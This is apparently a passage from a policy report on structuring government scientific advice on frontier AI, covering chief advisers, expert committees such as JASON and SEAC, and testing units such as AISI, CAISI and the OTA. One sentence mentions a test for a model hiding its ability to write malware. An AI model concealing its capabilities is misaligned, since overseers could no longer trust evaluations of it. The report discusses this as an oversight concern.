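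Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer for Northern Ireland, sat on the health department's management board, was responsible for its public health policy, and had an operational role during the pandemic. He told the inquiry that it was almost like trying to "wear two hats", but maintained that his professional advice was independent. Hallett found it difficult to see how he could have advised Northern Ireland's ministers as a group without the department's interests influencing his advice. She recommended making the post an independent advisory role, with no managerial responsibilities in the department.

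The management role was more of a problem than government employment. Frank Atherton, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, was also a government employee and reported a high degree of independence. Northern Ireland may have combined the jobs partly because it is small, and a small state that builds an AI unit will face the same pressure to combine them.

The roles of scientific advisers were unclear in Scotland and Wales. Scotland had a part-time Chief Scientific Adviser, usually on loan from a university, and a separate chief scientist for health, David Crossman, who reported to the Chief Medical Officer. Crossman had no part in the pandemic response until March 2020, was at times unsure where his post fitted in, and doubted that speaking up earlier would have had much effect. Similar confusion about Wales's two chief scientific advisers probably led the UK government to assume that the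 wrong one should represent Wales at SAGE. Hallett suggested that the devolved governments consider defining these roles more clearly in their pandemic plans.

### The prime minister's AI adviser

Jade Leung became AI adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, in August 2025 while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. According to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung would report to the prime minister and the science secretary and split time between Downing Street and the institute. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that Leung had led governance work at OpenAI until 2023 and replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July.

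The advantage of this double role was that the prime minister could question someone who knew how AISI ran its tests and what they had missed. Washington had no such link, and the US testing centre, then called CAISI, had only a peripheral part in the 2026 decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre seems to have tested the model itself days before it went offline, but the outcome depended on people the president listened to, including the former White House AI "czar" David Sacks. Transformer contrasts this with the close links between AISI's staff and government. But AISI also had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it is hard to say how much Leung's access contributed.

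An adviser who also helps to run AISI has a conflict of interest when AISI makes a mistake. Suppose AISI finds no way around a model's safeguards, and criminals find one a month later. If the prime minister asks how bad the miss was, the adviser has to judge a team they helped to run. The adviser also has a stake in how the government divides funding, such as the £500 million that the November 2026 Budget put into a group of measures including testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools and hospitals.

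There is no public sign that this conflict affected Leung's advice, though private advice leaves few traces. The conflict was also milder than McBride's, because AISI does not regulate companies and so has fewer decisions to defend. AISI was new and ministers might otherwise have ignored it, so the direct line was probably worth the risk. As the unit grows, it makes more sense for the adviser to be able to consult any of its testers without managing them.

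Leung left both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Leung is still involved in both places, as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has also taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office. The government promised a new AI adviser "in due course". In late October Downing Street was still looking for someone to cover jobs and public services as well as frontier AI, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. An adviser covering all three subjects may have little time for model tests.

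Vallance is back at the centre too, as chair of the AI Taskforce, with a direct line to the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads the Taskforce day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). But the Taskforce exists to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, including the use of AI in public services. Responsibility for AISI was to move into the same central office, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Vallance's position is therefore closer to McBride's in 2020 than to his own that year. He is a scientist with a programme to deliver, and he would find it awkward to tell the prime minister that it should slow down.

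### Comparable posts in other countries

Most comparable posts cover all of science. In the United States, the president's science adviser usually also serves as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a post that requires Senate confirmation. Canada's Chief Science Advisor, a post created in 2017, reports to the prime minister and the science minister. India's Principal Scientific Adviser has chaired an advisory group on AI governance. A general adviser can weigh AI against other risks and has no testing unit to defend, but will need specialists to explain AI evaluations.

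Posts devoted to AI vary more. Sacks was an investor whose White House role was to steer policy, so his post is a poor model for a scientific adviser. The EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser works inside the regulator, some distance from the politicians who lead the Commission.

### Designing the post

Reporting to the head of government gives an adviser influence and speed, but it also ties the post to one politician. The Downing Street policy unit, for example, had gaps to fill after Starmer left. The chief scientific adviser's arrangement looks more durable because a permanent official manages the adviser, who has a guaranteed right to go to the prime minister. This arrangement works only if the official cannot block that access.

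**Full-time or part-time.** The main adviser should probably be full-time, because frontier AI now raises urgent questions even when there is no crisis. Northern Ireland's chief scientific adviser for health went from part-time to the equivalent of full-time once the pandemic began. A part-time adviser can stay active in research, however, and can more easily be blunt because they have another job to go back to.

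**Attending key meetings.** Atherton regularly attended the Welsh Cabinet from March 2020. In London that spring, Vallance found it less clear how science advice reached a new set of ministerial groups, though it still went directly into Downing Street meetings. Vallance said the government got better at asking and framing questions after it simplified the system in May. Because committees come and go, the adviser should have the right to attend any meeting that makes decisions on frontier AI, starting with Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee. But an adviser who is always present may start to look like one of the decision-makers, so they should be allowed to speak only on the evidence.

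Publishing scientific advice lets outsiders find errors and makes it harder for a minister to misquote it. Wales began publishing its Chief Medical Officer's advice notes in May 2020. AISI published De Zoete and Burnikell's letter on AI because Burnham asked it to, which is welcome but leaves the choice with the prime minister. Governments have good reason to withhold some details, such as attack methods and intelligence. Publishing only the scientific advice also has a drawback. GO-Science points out that, during the pandemic, it was the only advice to decision-makers that faced public scrutiny in this way. A reasonable rule is to publish advice after the decision, with such details removed.

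The second adviser needs access to the same leader and the same data, and should not work for the unit that produced the results. In Britain, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser could fill this role, since they already have an office and a network of departmental advisers and do not run AISI. They would need a few AI specialists to redo the calculations. Where the two advisers' answers differ, leaders learn which assumption matters, though they may find it annoying to hear two answers.

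**Cover for absence.** Whitty had three deputies. When Scotland's Chief Medical Officer resigned in April 2020, a deputy who had been in post for five years took over. The AI adviser's post, by contrast, was empty for about two weeks in 2025 and for at least three in 2026. A deputy needs the same security clearance and should attend some of the meetings before they have to stand in.

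## Setting up an advisory committee

An advisory committee brings in outsiders who earn their living elsewhere, which helps because in-house advisers who talk every day can easily come to share the same blind spots. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes such panels as relatively cheap and quick to set up. They can still go wrong if politicians choose friendly members, industry gets too many seats, or officials ignore the advice. Whether these problems arise depends largely on choices officials make before the committee first meets.

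### Remit

In 1990 the British government set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a group of independent scientists, to advise the agriculture and health departments on BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE destroys the brains of cattle, and nobody knew then whether people could catch it from beef. A public inquiry into the government's handling of the disease, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that SEAC had ended up giving policy advice on almost every BSE decision the government faced, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*. SEAC's members had not expected this role and to some extent did not want it.

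A committee in that position in effect makes decisions for which voters cannot hold it responsible, while ministers can say they only followed the science. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a journal editorial, blamed the government for pushing expert committees into a prominent public role in policy and accused it of manipulating SEAC.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on defence since 1960, avoids this problem by turning work down. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), it requires questions to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and it does not advise on policy. One early question was whether a satellite could detect the infrared signature of an enemy missile launch. JASON also discourages requests for social science, because its members don't think they would do it well. A similar committee on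 frontier AI could be asked whether a test would catch a model that was hiding its ability to write malware, but not whether the government should allow the model.

In the United States, officials must put the remit in writing. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups with outside members that the president or an agency uses for advice. Under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), such a committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter stating its objectives, scope and duties, whom it reports to, which agency supports it, what it will cost and how often it will meet. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has set a different term.

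A two-year limit is sensible for AI, since a remit from 2024 would already look dated. The limit also makes it easier for a government to drop a committee it finds awkward, although a determined government can abolish one before its term ends. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* counted about 160 US committees that the Trump administration eliminated in 2025, almost a third of them against the advice of the agencies in charge.

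A committee's remit can also be too wide for its number of members. In August 2025 the US Energy Department ended six committees on fields such as high-energy physics and scientific computing, and later replaced them with one. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on the computing committee, asked how good advice could be from people with "only passing knowledge" of some areas. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that scientists were still raising this concern more than a year later. An AI committee covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and jobs would have the same problem. With 12 members, it would have about three people on each subject.

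### Selection

The Federal Advisory Committee Act calls for membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's work. It also calls for safeguards against undue influence from special interests or whoever appoints the members. But the Act gives no formula for balance, and agencies achieve it differently from one committee to another, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* from the Congressional Research Service.

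Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance requirement at all. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), a federal appeals court held that they could not enforce it for committees that advise on trade. But in March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the health secretary's new appointments to the vaccine committee because the new selection was probably unbalanced. The secretary had dismissed the committee's 17 previous members. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, reprinted from the journal *Nature*, describes this case and the Energy Department's changes.

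Correcting an unbalanced committee through a lawsuit is slow, so it is better to define balance in the charter. For an AI committee, the definition could require at least two people who have broken models' safeguards themselves, two who defend real networks, one who can read a statistical analysis critically, and one who thinks the government is exaggerating the risk.

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019, shows what can happen without such a rule. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel reports that the group dropped its ethical red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance in favour of what industry representatives called a positive vision. The guidelines still won praise around the world, so an unbalanced group can produce competent work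 that leaves out things it should have included.

Members do not all have to be scientists. A US committee on long COVID, which the Trump administration has since ended, gave patients an equal voice with doctors and researchers, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers. Then the Trump administration cut* (2026). An AI committee might include someone who runs a hospital's computers, since that person knows how long it takes to install a security fix in practice.

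JASON's own leaders choose its members, so politicians have no say in selection. This gives the government one less way to shape the group's advice. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and channeled the rest, told it to accept three particular people. JASON replied that the three did not meet its criteria and lost the contract, but a more senior Pentagon office soon took the group on.

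But groups that pick their own members tend to pick people like themselves. JASON began with about 20 physicists and admitted other scientists in the 1970s only after some acrimony. In 2011, half of its members were still physicists and only 10% were women. A new AI committee would probably work better if a national academy or another scientific body proposed a shortlist and the minister chose from it.

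### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for a developer, taken its research money or owned its shares. Excluding all of them could leave a committee that knows much less than the companies it discusses. The best evidence on how much these ties matter comes from the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, because they declare their interests and then vote on the record.

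Peter Lurie and colleagues, in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. In total, 28% of participants declared one, but only 1% of committee members stood aside. For the 76 meetings that voted on a particular drug, Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict. The margin became less favourable to the drug in most cases, but the majority never changed sides. That last result is more believable because Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against industry influence.

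*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It compared the votes of members with different ties using logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a vote for the company divided by the chance of a vote against it. The last column below converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company.

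| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to a member without ties | Chance of voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug is under review | 1.49 | 60% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 | 83% |

The two studies are fairly consistent. At a rate of 28%, about three members of a 12-person committee would have a tie. If each of them is 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the company, that adds about a third of a vote, which would rarely change the outcome. If all three sat on the company's advisory board, it would add about one vote, which would matter in a close vote.

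Both studies support excluding people whose only tie is to the company under discussion, especially those who advise it, but not every expert with industry ties. Even this is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because companies may invite people who already like their products, in which case the tie did not cause the vote. The Phillips Inquiry similarly thought that British committees should not rule out the best-qualified people over conflicts of interest, but that members should declare them.

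Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about ties to competing companies may not carry over to AI policy. A scientist paid by two rival drug companies has reasons to lean either way on one company's drug. Someone with shares in two AI companies is in a similar position when the committee discusses a single model. But if the question is whether every developer should have to accept government testing, both shareholdings give that person a reason to lean the same way. The committee should check conflicts for each question, not just at appointment, and members with large shareholdings should stay out of discussions about regulating the whole industry.

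Some US boards on AI have had much closer ties to industry than this. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-person AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for what. Chief executives are useful for this kind of work because they can commit their companies, but they are poorly placed to advise the government on whether to believe those companies. The board lost its members in January 2025, when the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

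The president's science council, which advises on all of science and technology, now has a similar make-up. President Trump named 13 members in March 2026, most of whom run, founded or invest in technology companies. They include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Three of the six companies that later signed the White House Accord therefore have a leader or founder on the council. John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, is one of the few members best known for research. The members know the industry, but the council does not seem to offer a balance of viewpoints on frontier AI.

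FDA drug committees give industry a representative who can speak but not vote. An AI committee could likewise hear from developers without giving them a vote, then ask them to leave before it discusses its conclusions.

### Secretariat and money

Part-time members depend on officials to write their papers, set their agenda and pass on their advice. SEAC and the agriculture ministry once badly misunderstood each other over slaughterhouses, where workers had to remove the spinal cord from each carcass because it could carry BSE. Committee members had watched a demonstration and believed the cord was easy to remove cleanly, so they advised that no further action against contamination was needed. Officials knew some contamination was happening and took the advice to mean that it was no cause for concern.

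Each side had acted reasonably on what it believed. A good secretariat would have written down the factual assumptions behind the advice and asked the ministry to confirm them. For AI, the secretariat might write that the committee assumes the company's filter is switched on for all customers, and then have the testing unit check.

Under the Advisory Committee Act, a federal official must call or approve every meeting, be present throughout, and in most cases approve the agenda. The official can also end a meeting if they think that is in the public interest. These powers help keep a committee within its remit, but they also let an agency avoid advice by not asking for it. In 2025 the leaders of the National Institutes of Health cut thousands of research projects without convening either of the two panels that had traditionally advised on such changes. An AI committee's chair should therefore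 be able to call a meeting and add items to the agenda.

Funding can be a weak point even for a group that chooses its own members and questions. JASON worked under an umbrella contract between the Pentagon and MITRE, a non-profit company that managed the group. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) explains that any agency could order a study by adding a task to that contract. The contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. On 28 March the Pentagon cancelled the competition for its replacement and offered to pay for one study, which left other agencies no way to order more.

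The Pentagon said that it now needed only one study and that the change made economic sense, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The saving was small. JASON cost about $7 million a year and produced 12 to 15 reports, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats* from POGO, a group that monitors US government spending. That is roughly half a million dollars per report. Aftergood suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, but an official who knew the contract well did not know the reason.

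On 25 April the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons and had three JASON studies under way or planned, gave the group a temporary eight-month contract. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019). FAS reported a year later that the Pentagon had then requested no money for JASON in its next budget, and that the House of Representatives had added $3 million for overheads.

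JASON had many customers, but they could pay it through only one contract. It survived because another agency needed its work and Congress noticed in time. A new AI committee will not have 60 years of goodwill to draw on, so it should have its own budget line for its whole term, ideally from a department that doesn't run the tests the committee reviews.

### Access to secrets

All of JASON's members have top-secret clearances, and half to three-quarters of their studies are classified. They meet for six weeks each summer in California. In 2004 the pay was $850 a day, about a tenth of what Finkbeiner says they could earn from industry.

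Outsiders are especially useful for secret work because so few people check it otherwise. JASON's members argue that classified science comes from small, isolated groups who can't send it out for ordinary peer review, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. A government's most sensitive AI tests have the same problem. If only five people in the country know how a unit tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and all five helped design the test, nobody outside the design team can check it for gaps.

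Anecdotes suggest that JASON's reviews have helped stop impractical weapons projects. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid $20,000 for a review of a proposed hafnium bomb, which was supposed to be as powerful as a small atomic bomb but the size of a hand grenade. The scientists found fatal flaws, and Congress cancelled the programme soon afterwards. JASON also concluded that an electric gun small enough to fit on a tank was not practical, and the Pentagon dropped it.

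However, these stories mostly come from people who like JASON. The group does not formally track what happens to its studies, many of which go into classified programmes, so its overall success rate is unknown. An AI committee could easily do better by keeping a private list of its findings and checking a year later which were right and which were used.

Members who see details of a company's unreleased model should agree not to consult for its competitors for a fixed period, because a security clearance does not prevent them from doing so. Clearing a subgroup of four or five members in advance is also sensible, since vetting can take months.

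### Publication

BSE is mainly known as a story of false reassurance. A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood, which advised the government before SEAC existed, concluded in 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Over the following years the reassurance was repeated far more than the warning.

Phillips found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and when the government announced in March 1996 that people had probably caught the disease, the public felt betrayed. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

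A committee, like a single adviser, should publish its advice in its own words. Each piece of advice should state how confident the committee is, what evidence would change its mind, and the date by which it will review the advice. The date matters most for AI, because a finding such as "we found no way around the safeguards" may no longer hold three months later. The chair should be allowed to correct a minister in public. This will be uncomfortable, but it should rarely be necessary if ministers know the chair can do it.

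US law goes further and opens committee meetings to the public by default. An agency can close part of a meeting if it gives its reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. If a committee that advises the president makes a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing. That last rule seems well worth copying, with a deadline of perhaps two months for AI.

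Governments can get around these rules by not calling a group a committee. In April 2025 the US energy secretary privately chose five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change to review the science. The department did not announce the group. Its own internal reviewers called parts of the draft report "misleading" and "factually incorrect", but this emerged only when two advocacy groups sued. A court ruled in favour of the advocacy groups in January 2026, after the report had already come out.

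People are more reluctant to admit doubt or change their minds in open meetings, where reporters are present. Much of a frontier AI committee's material will be sensitive anyway, so the committee would probably do better to meet in private and then publish its conclusions and any dissents, with the dissenters' names.

### How the AI committees compare

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The European Commission appoints up to 60 members to the panel for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of any AI provider and publicly declare their interests.

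The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. This is a strong power for a part-time group, and it partly solves the problem of an agency that prefers not to ask for advice.

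The UN's scientific panel gets much of its legitimacy from how its members were chosen. The secretary-general proposed the 40 members from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years, over American objections. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach came out soon enough after the incident to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report* has more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel whose members come from about 30 countries and several international organisations. Its latest edition, from February, is broader than the brief but goes out of date faster.

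| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | What members may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security AI board (2024–25) | Homeland security secretary | The department | What the department shares, plus what members know from their own companies |
| US president's science council | The president | Energy Department | What federal agencies share |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Published evidence, plus company information that the Commission requests for it |
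| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UN and voluntary donors | Published evidence, plus what companies and governments volunteer |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | UK government | Mostly published evidence |
| JASON | Its own leaders | Agencies that order studies | Classified material, for most studies |

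The advisory bodies with the broadest membership have the least access to confidential information. The UN panel can speak for scientists from many countries, but it can't examine unreleased models or read intelligence reports. JASON's members can read intelligence reports, but they have no representative role. The EU panel comes closest to combining independence with access, because it can ask the Commission to use its legal powers to get information from a company. A national committee could also come close to combining the two by having its own testing unit share full results with members who hold security clearances.

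### What to ask a committee to do

An advisory committee should not try to test frontier models, because testing takes engineers who work with the same tools every week. A committee of 15 members who each give eight days a year supplies 120 days of work, or about half of one full-time employee. Even JASON would supply only about 1,200 days, or five to six full-time staff, if 40 members all came for the full six weeks of the summer session, and in practice some come for part of it or skip a year.

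Committees are also slow. US rules normally require 15 days' public notice of a meeting, and busy members can rarely meet at short notice anyway. The chair can ask two or three members to answer an urgent question by phone, but the minister should know that the answers are those members' personal views, not the committee's.

Review suits a committee much better, because an expert may need only a day to find a serious flaw in six months of someone else's work. The committee could read the testing unit's report on a model's safeguards and ask whether the results would have looked much the same if the safeguards had been weak. If so, the minister has learned little from the test. Once a year, the committee could also score the unit's judgments from the previous year against what happened. The unit's staff would find it awkward to score their own work, and the minister can't do it for them.

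## Setting up and staffing a standing technical unit

The tests that a committee reviews have to come from a permanent body with its own staff. The oldest of these bodies for AI began work only in mid-2023, so none has much of a record yet. The US Congress has a longer record to learn from, having run its own technical unit, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for more than two decades before closing it.

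### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and it opened two years later. Legislators had been arguing with the Nixon administration about supersonic airliners, missile defence and an oil pipeline across Alaska, and the administration had most of the experts. *Technology Assessment* (1994), a speech by Blair, an OTA assistant director, recalls Senator Edward Kennedy's warning that Congress would become "more and more dependent on administration facts and figures". A government that relies on AI companies' own test results is in a similar position.

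A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose the director for a six-year term and decided which studies to do. At first, board members also helped appoint staff. They gave this up in the late 1970s, which Blair considered crucial to the office's reputation for objectivity.

By the 1990s about 200 people worked at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and two-thirds of them were researchers. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, so the office recruited others for particular studies. About 40% of the researchers had temporary appointments, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to almost $22 million in 1995, or roughly $33 million in 2019 prices.

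A study went through five steps:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for it, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. The office's staff checked that interest was broad and bipartisan, then wrote a proposal for the board to approve.
3. A project team did the research, with contractors for the larger pieces of analysis. A panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to criticise the work, but did not have to agree on anything.
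4. Outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred, read the draft.
5. The board checked that the office had followed its own procedure and authorised the report's release.

The process typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overheads. The reports set out options and their consequences but rarely recommended one.

Blair describes a board member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. Blair thought the member had done both of his jobs properly, since he had confirmed with his vote that the office had done the study fairly and had then represented his constituents. A minister should likewise be able to accept an AI unit's report as fair and still oppose some of its options.

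### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 the new Republican leaders of Congress wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment would supply about a tenth of the cut. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge, praised the office's "good, solid professionals" but said other congressional agencies did the same work. Critics had also complained for years that the office's reports arrived after Congress had decided.

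Some conservatives thought the office was biased as well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces much of this distrust to a paper the office produced in the 1980s, which was sceptical about Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan. The OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage said they were also unsympathetic to missile defence. The shield's critics were probably right about the physics, but the office would have been better protected against charges of bias if at least one reviewer had supported missile defence.

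John Gibbons, who ran the OTA for 14 years, had another explanation: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The office served every committee in Congress, so no committee depended on it enough to fight hard for its budget.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which ran out of money in February 1996. The office still legally exists because Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it.

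Congress took more than 20 years to rebuild about half of the staff it lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Supporters of closure had suggested that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, could take over the work. The GAO's head, who was dealing with severe cuts of his own, called this "not too feasible", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, and had produced 16 by 2019. That year the House voted $6 million to revive the OTA, but the final budget left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes this largely to a review that favored strengthening existing staff. The GAO also set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to doc.surf's *Office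 of Technology Assessment*, a copy of a wiki article.

An AI unit could sensibly copy the OTA's bipartisan board and outside reviewers, but not its timetable. AISI has measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete as doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow between 12-fold and 28-fold during a single OTA study. The 1972 act also barred the OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. That restriction would be unreasonable for an AI unit, though it may have been reasonable for an office that studied everything from health care to space transport.

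### AISI's origin as a taskforce

Britain started with a small, fast team and left the question of permanence for later. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce that had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Each taskforce was led by an investor who reported directly to the prime minister, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham for vaccines and the technology investor Ian Hogarth for AI. In both cases the government wanted an outsider with the money and political backing to hire quickly.

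According to UK AISI's list of milestones, within 11 weeks the taskforce had an advisory board and had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge. By the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute had more than 30 researchers by May 2024.

The vaccine comparison helped to get the AI taskforce started, but it doesn't apply to the longer-term work. The Vaccine Taskforce had a clear goal of getting enough working vaccine for the country, whereas a team that tests AI models never finishes because companies will keep releasing new ones. A body like this will need permanent funding and staffing arrangements within a year or two, even if it starts without them.

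The three main units now look quite different:

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce secretary's decision | Commission decision of January 2024, with duties under the AI Act |
| Host | UK science department; government has announced a move to the centre | NIST, within the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Current budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
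| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Less than a third of AISI's in mid-2026 | More than 125 in 2025, not all working on frontier models |
| Powers over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine providers |
| Publications | Test results, research, a trends report and free testing software | Guidelines; no new model assessments since June 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice for companies |

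### Mandate

CAISSI has seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. They range from testing for national security risks to analysing foreign competitors and writing voluntary standards. If it divided its $10 million equally, each task would get less than $600,000 a year, which pays for fewer than two technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. IFP also points out that the plan is worded as what agencies "should" do, so it doesn't legally oblige them to do it.

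AISI studies cyber misuse, safeguards, whether models behave as intended, how AI might influence people, and several other subjects. It also gives grants to outside researchers. AISI can cover this many subjects because it has far more money than a new unit would. A new unit with 20 staff should probably choose two or three. Cyber misuse and safeguards are good first choices because the government can contribute classified information and ministers already have to make decisions about them.

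Building tests costs more than running them, at least at first. IFP's budget for a fully equipped US centre includes $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running the tests and following the field. IFP expects development costs to fall, because a good set of tests can last for years without major changes. This seems optimistic, since models keep reaching almost perfect scores on older tests, so a unit should plan to keep at least some of its test builders.

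The mandate also has to specify whether the unit will regulate companies. AISI and CAISI don't, which may make companies more willing to show them unreleased models, but it also means nobody has to act on what they find. Transformer notes that neither the US government nor the AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. A reasonable compromise is to leave enforcement to another body, but require the department in charge of AI policy to reply in writing when the unit reports a serious risk.

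### Host department

NIST suits a testing unit because it has spent more than a century working out how to measure things. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and that could conflict with finding an American company's model unsafe. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Energy would bring national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War and State know more about military use and diplomacy, but under either one the centre would probably focus less on risks to the public at home.

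The White House is already taking a larger role in overseeing CAISI. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

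This could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, although critics fear it would become less independent. It also leaves the staff with several bosses. NIST still employs them and the head of NIST is their acting director, but the White House may have the most say over what they do. A formal move would at least clarify who approves and pays for the centre's reports.

A new unit does best in a department that has secure computers, doesn't promote the AI industry and will let the unit use its own hiring rules. Few departments meet all three conditions. The hiring rules are probably the hardest to change later, because when a department makes an exception for one team, the others soon ask for the same.

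### Legal basis and the US bills

Ministers can set up a unit in weeks without legislation, as happened in Britain, but they can close it just as quickly. Several members of Congress want to write CAISI into law, which would give it a defined job and make it harder for an administration to abolish.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has made the most progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule kept the bill at $20 million.

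According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates. The bill would also deny the centre any new regulatory power for five years and provide for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department.

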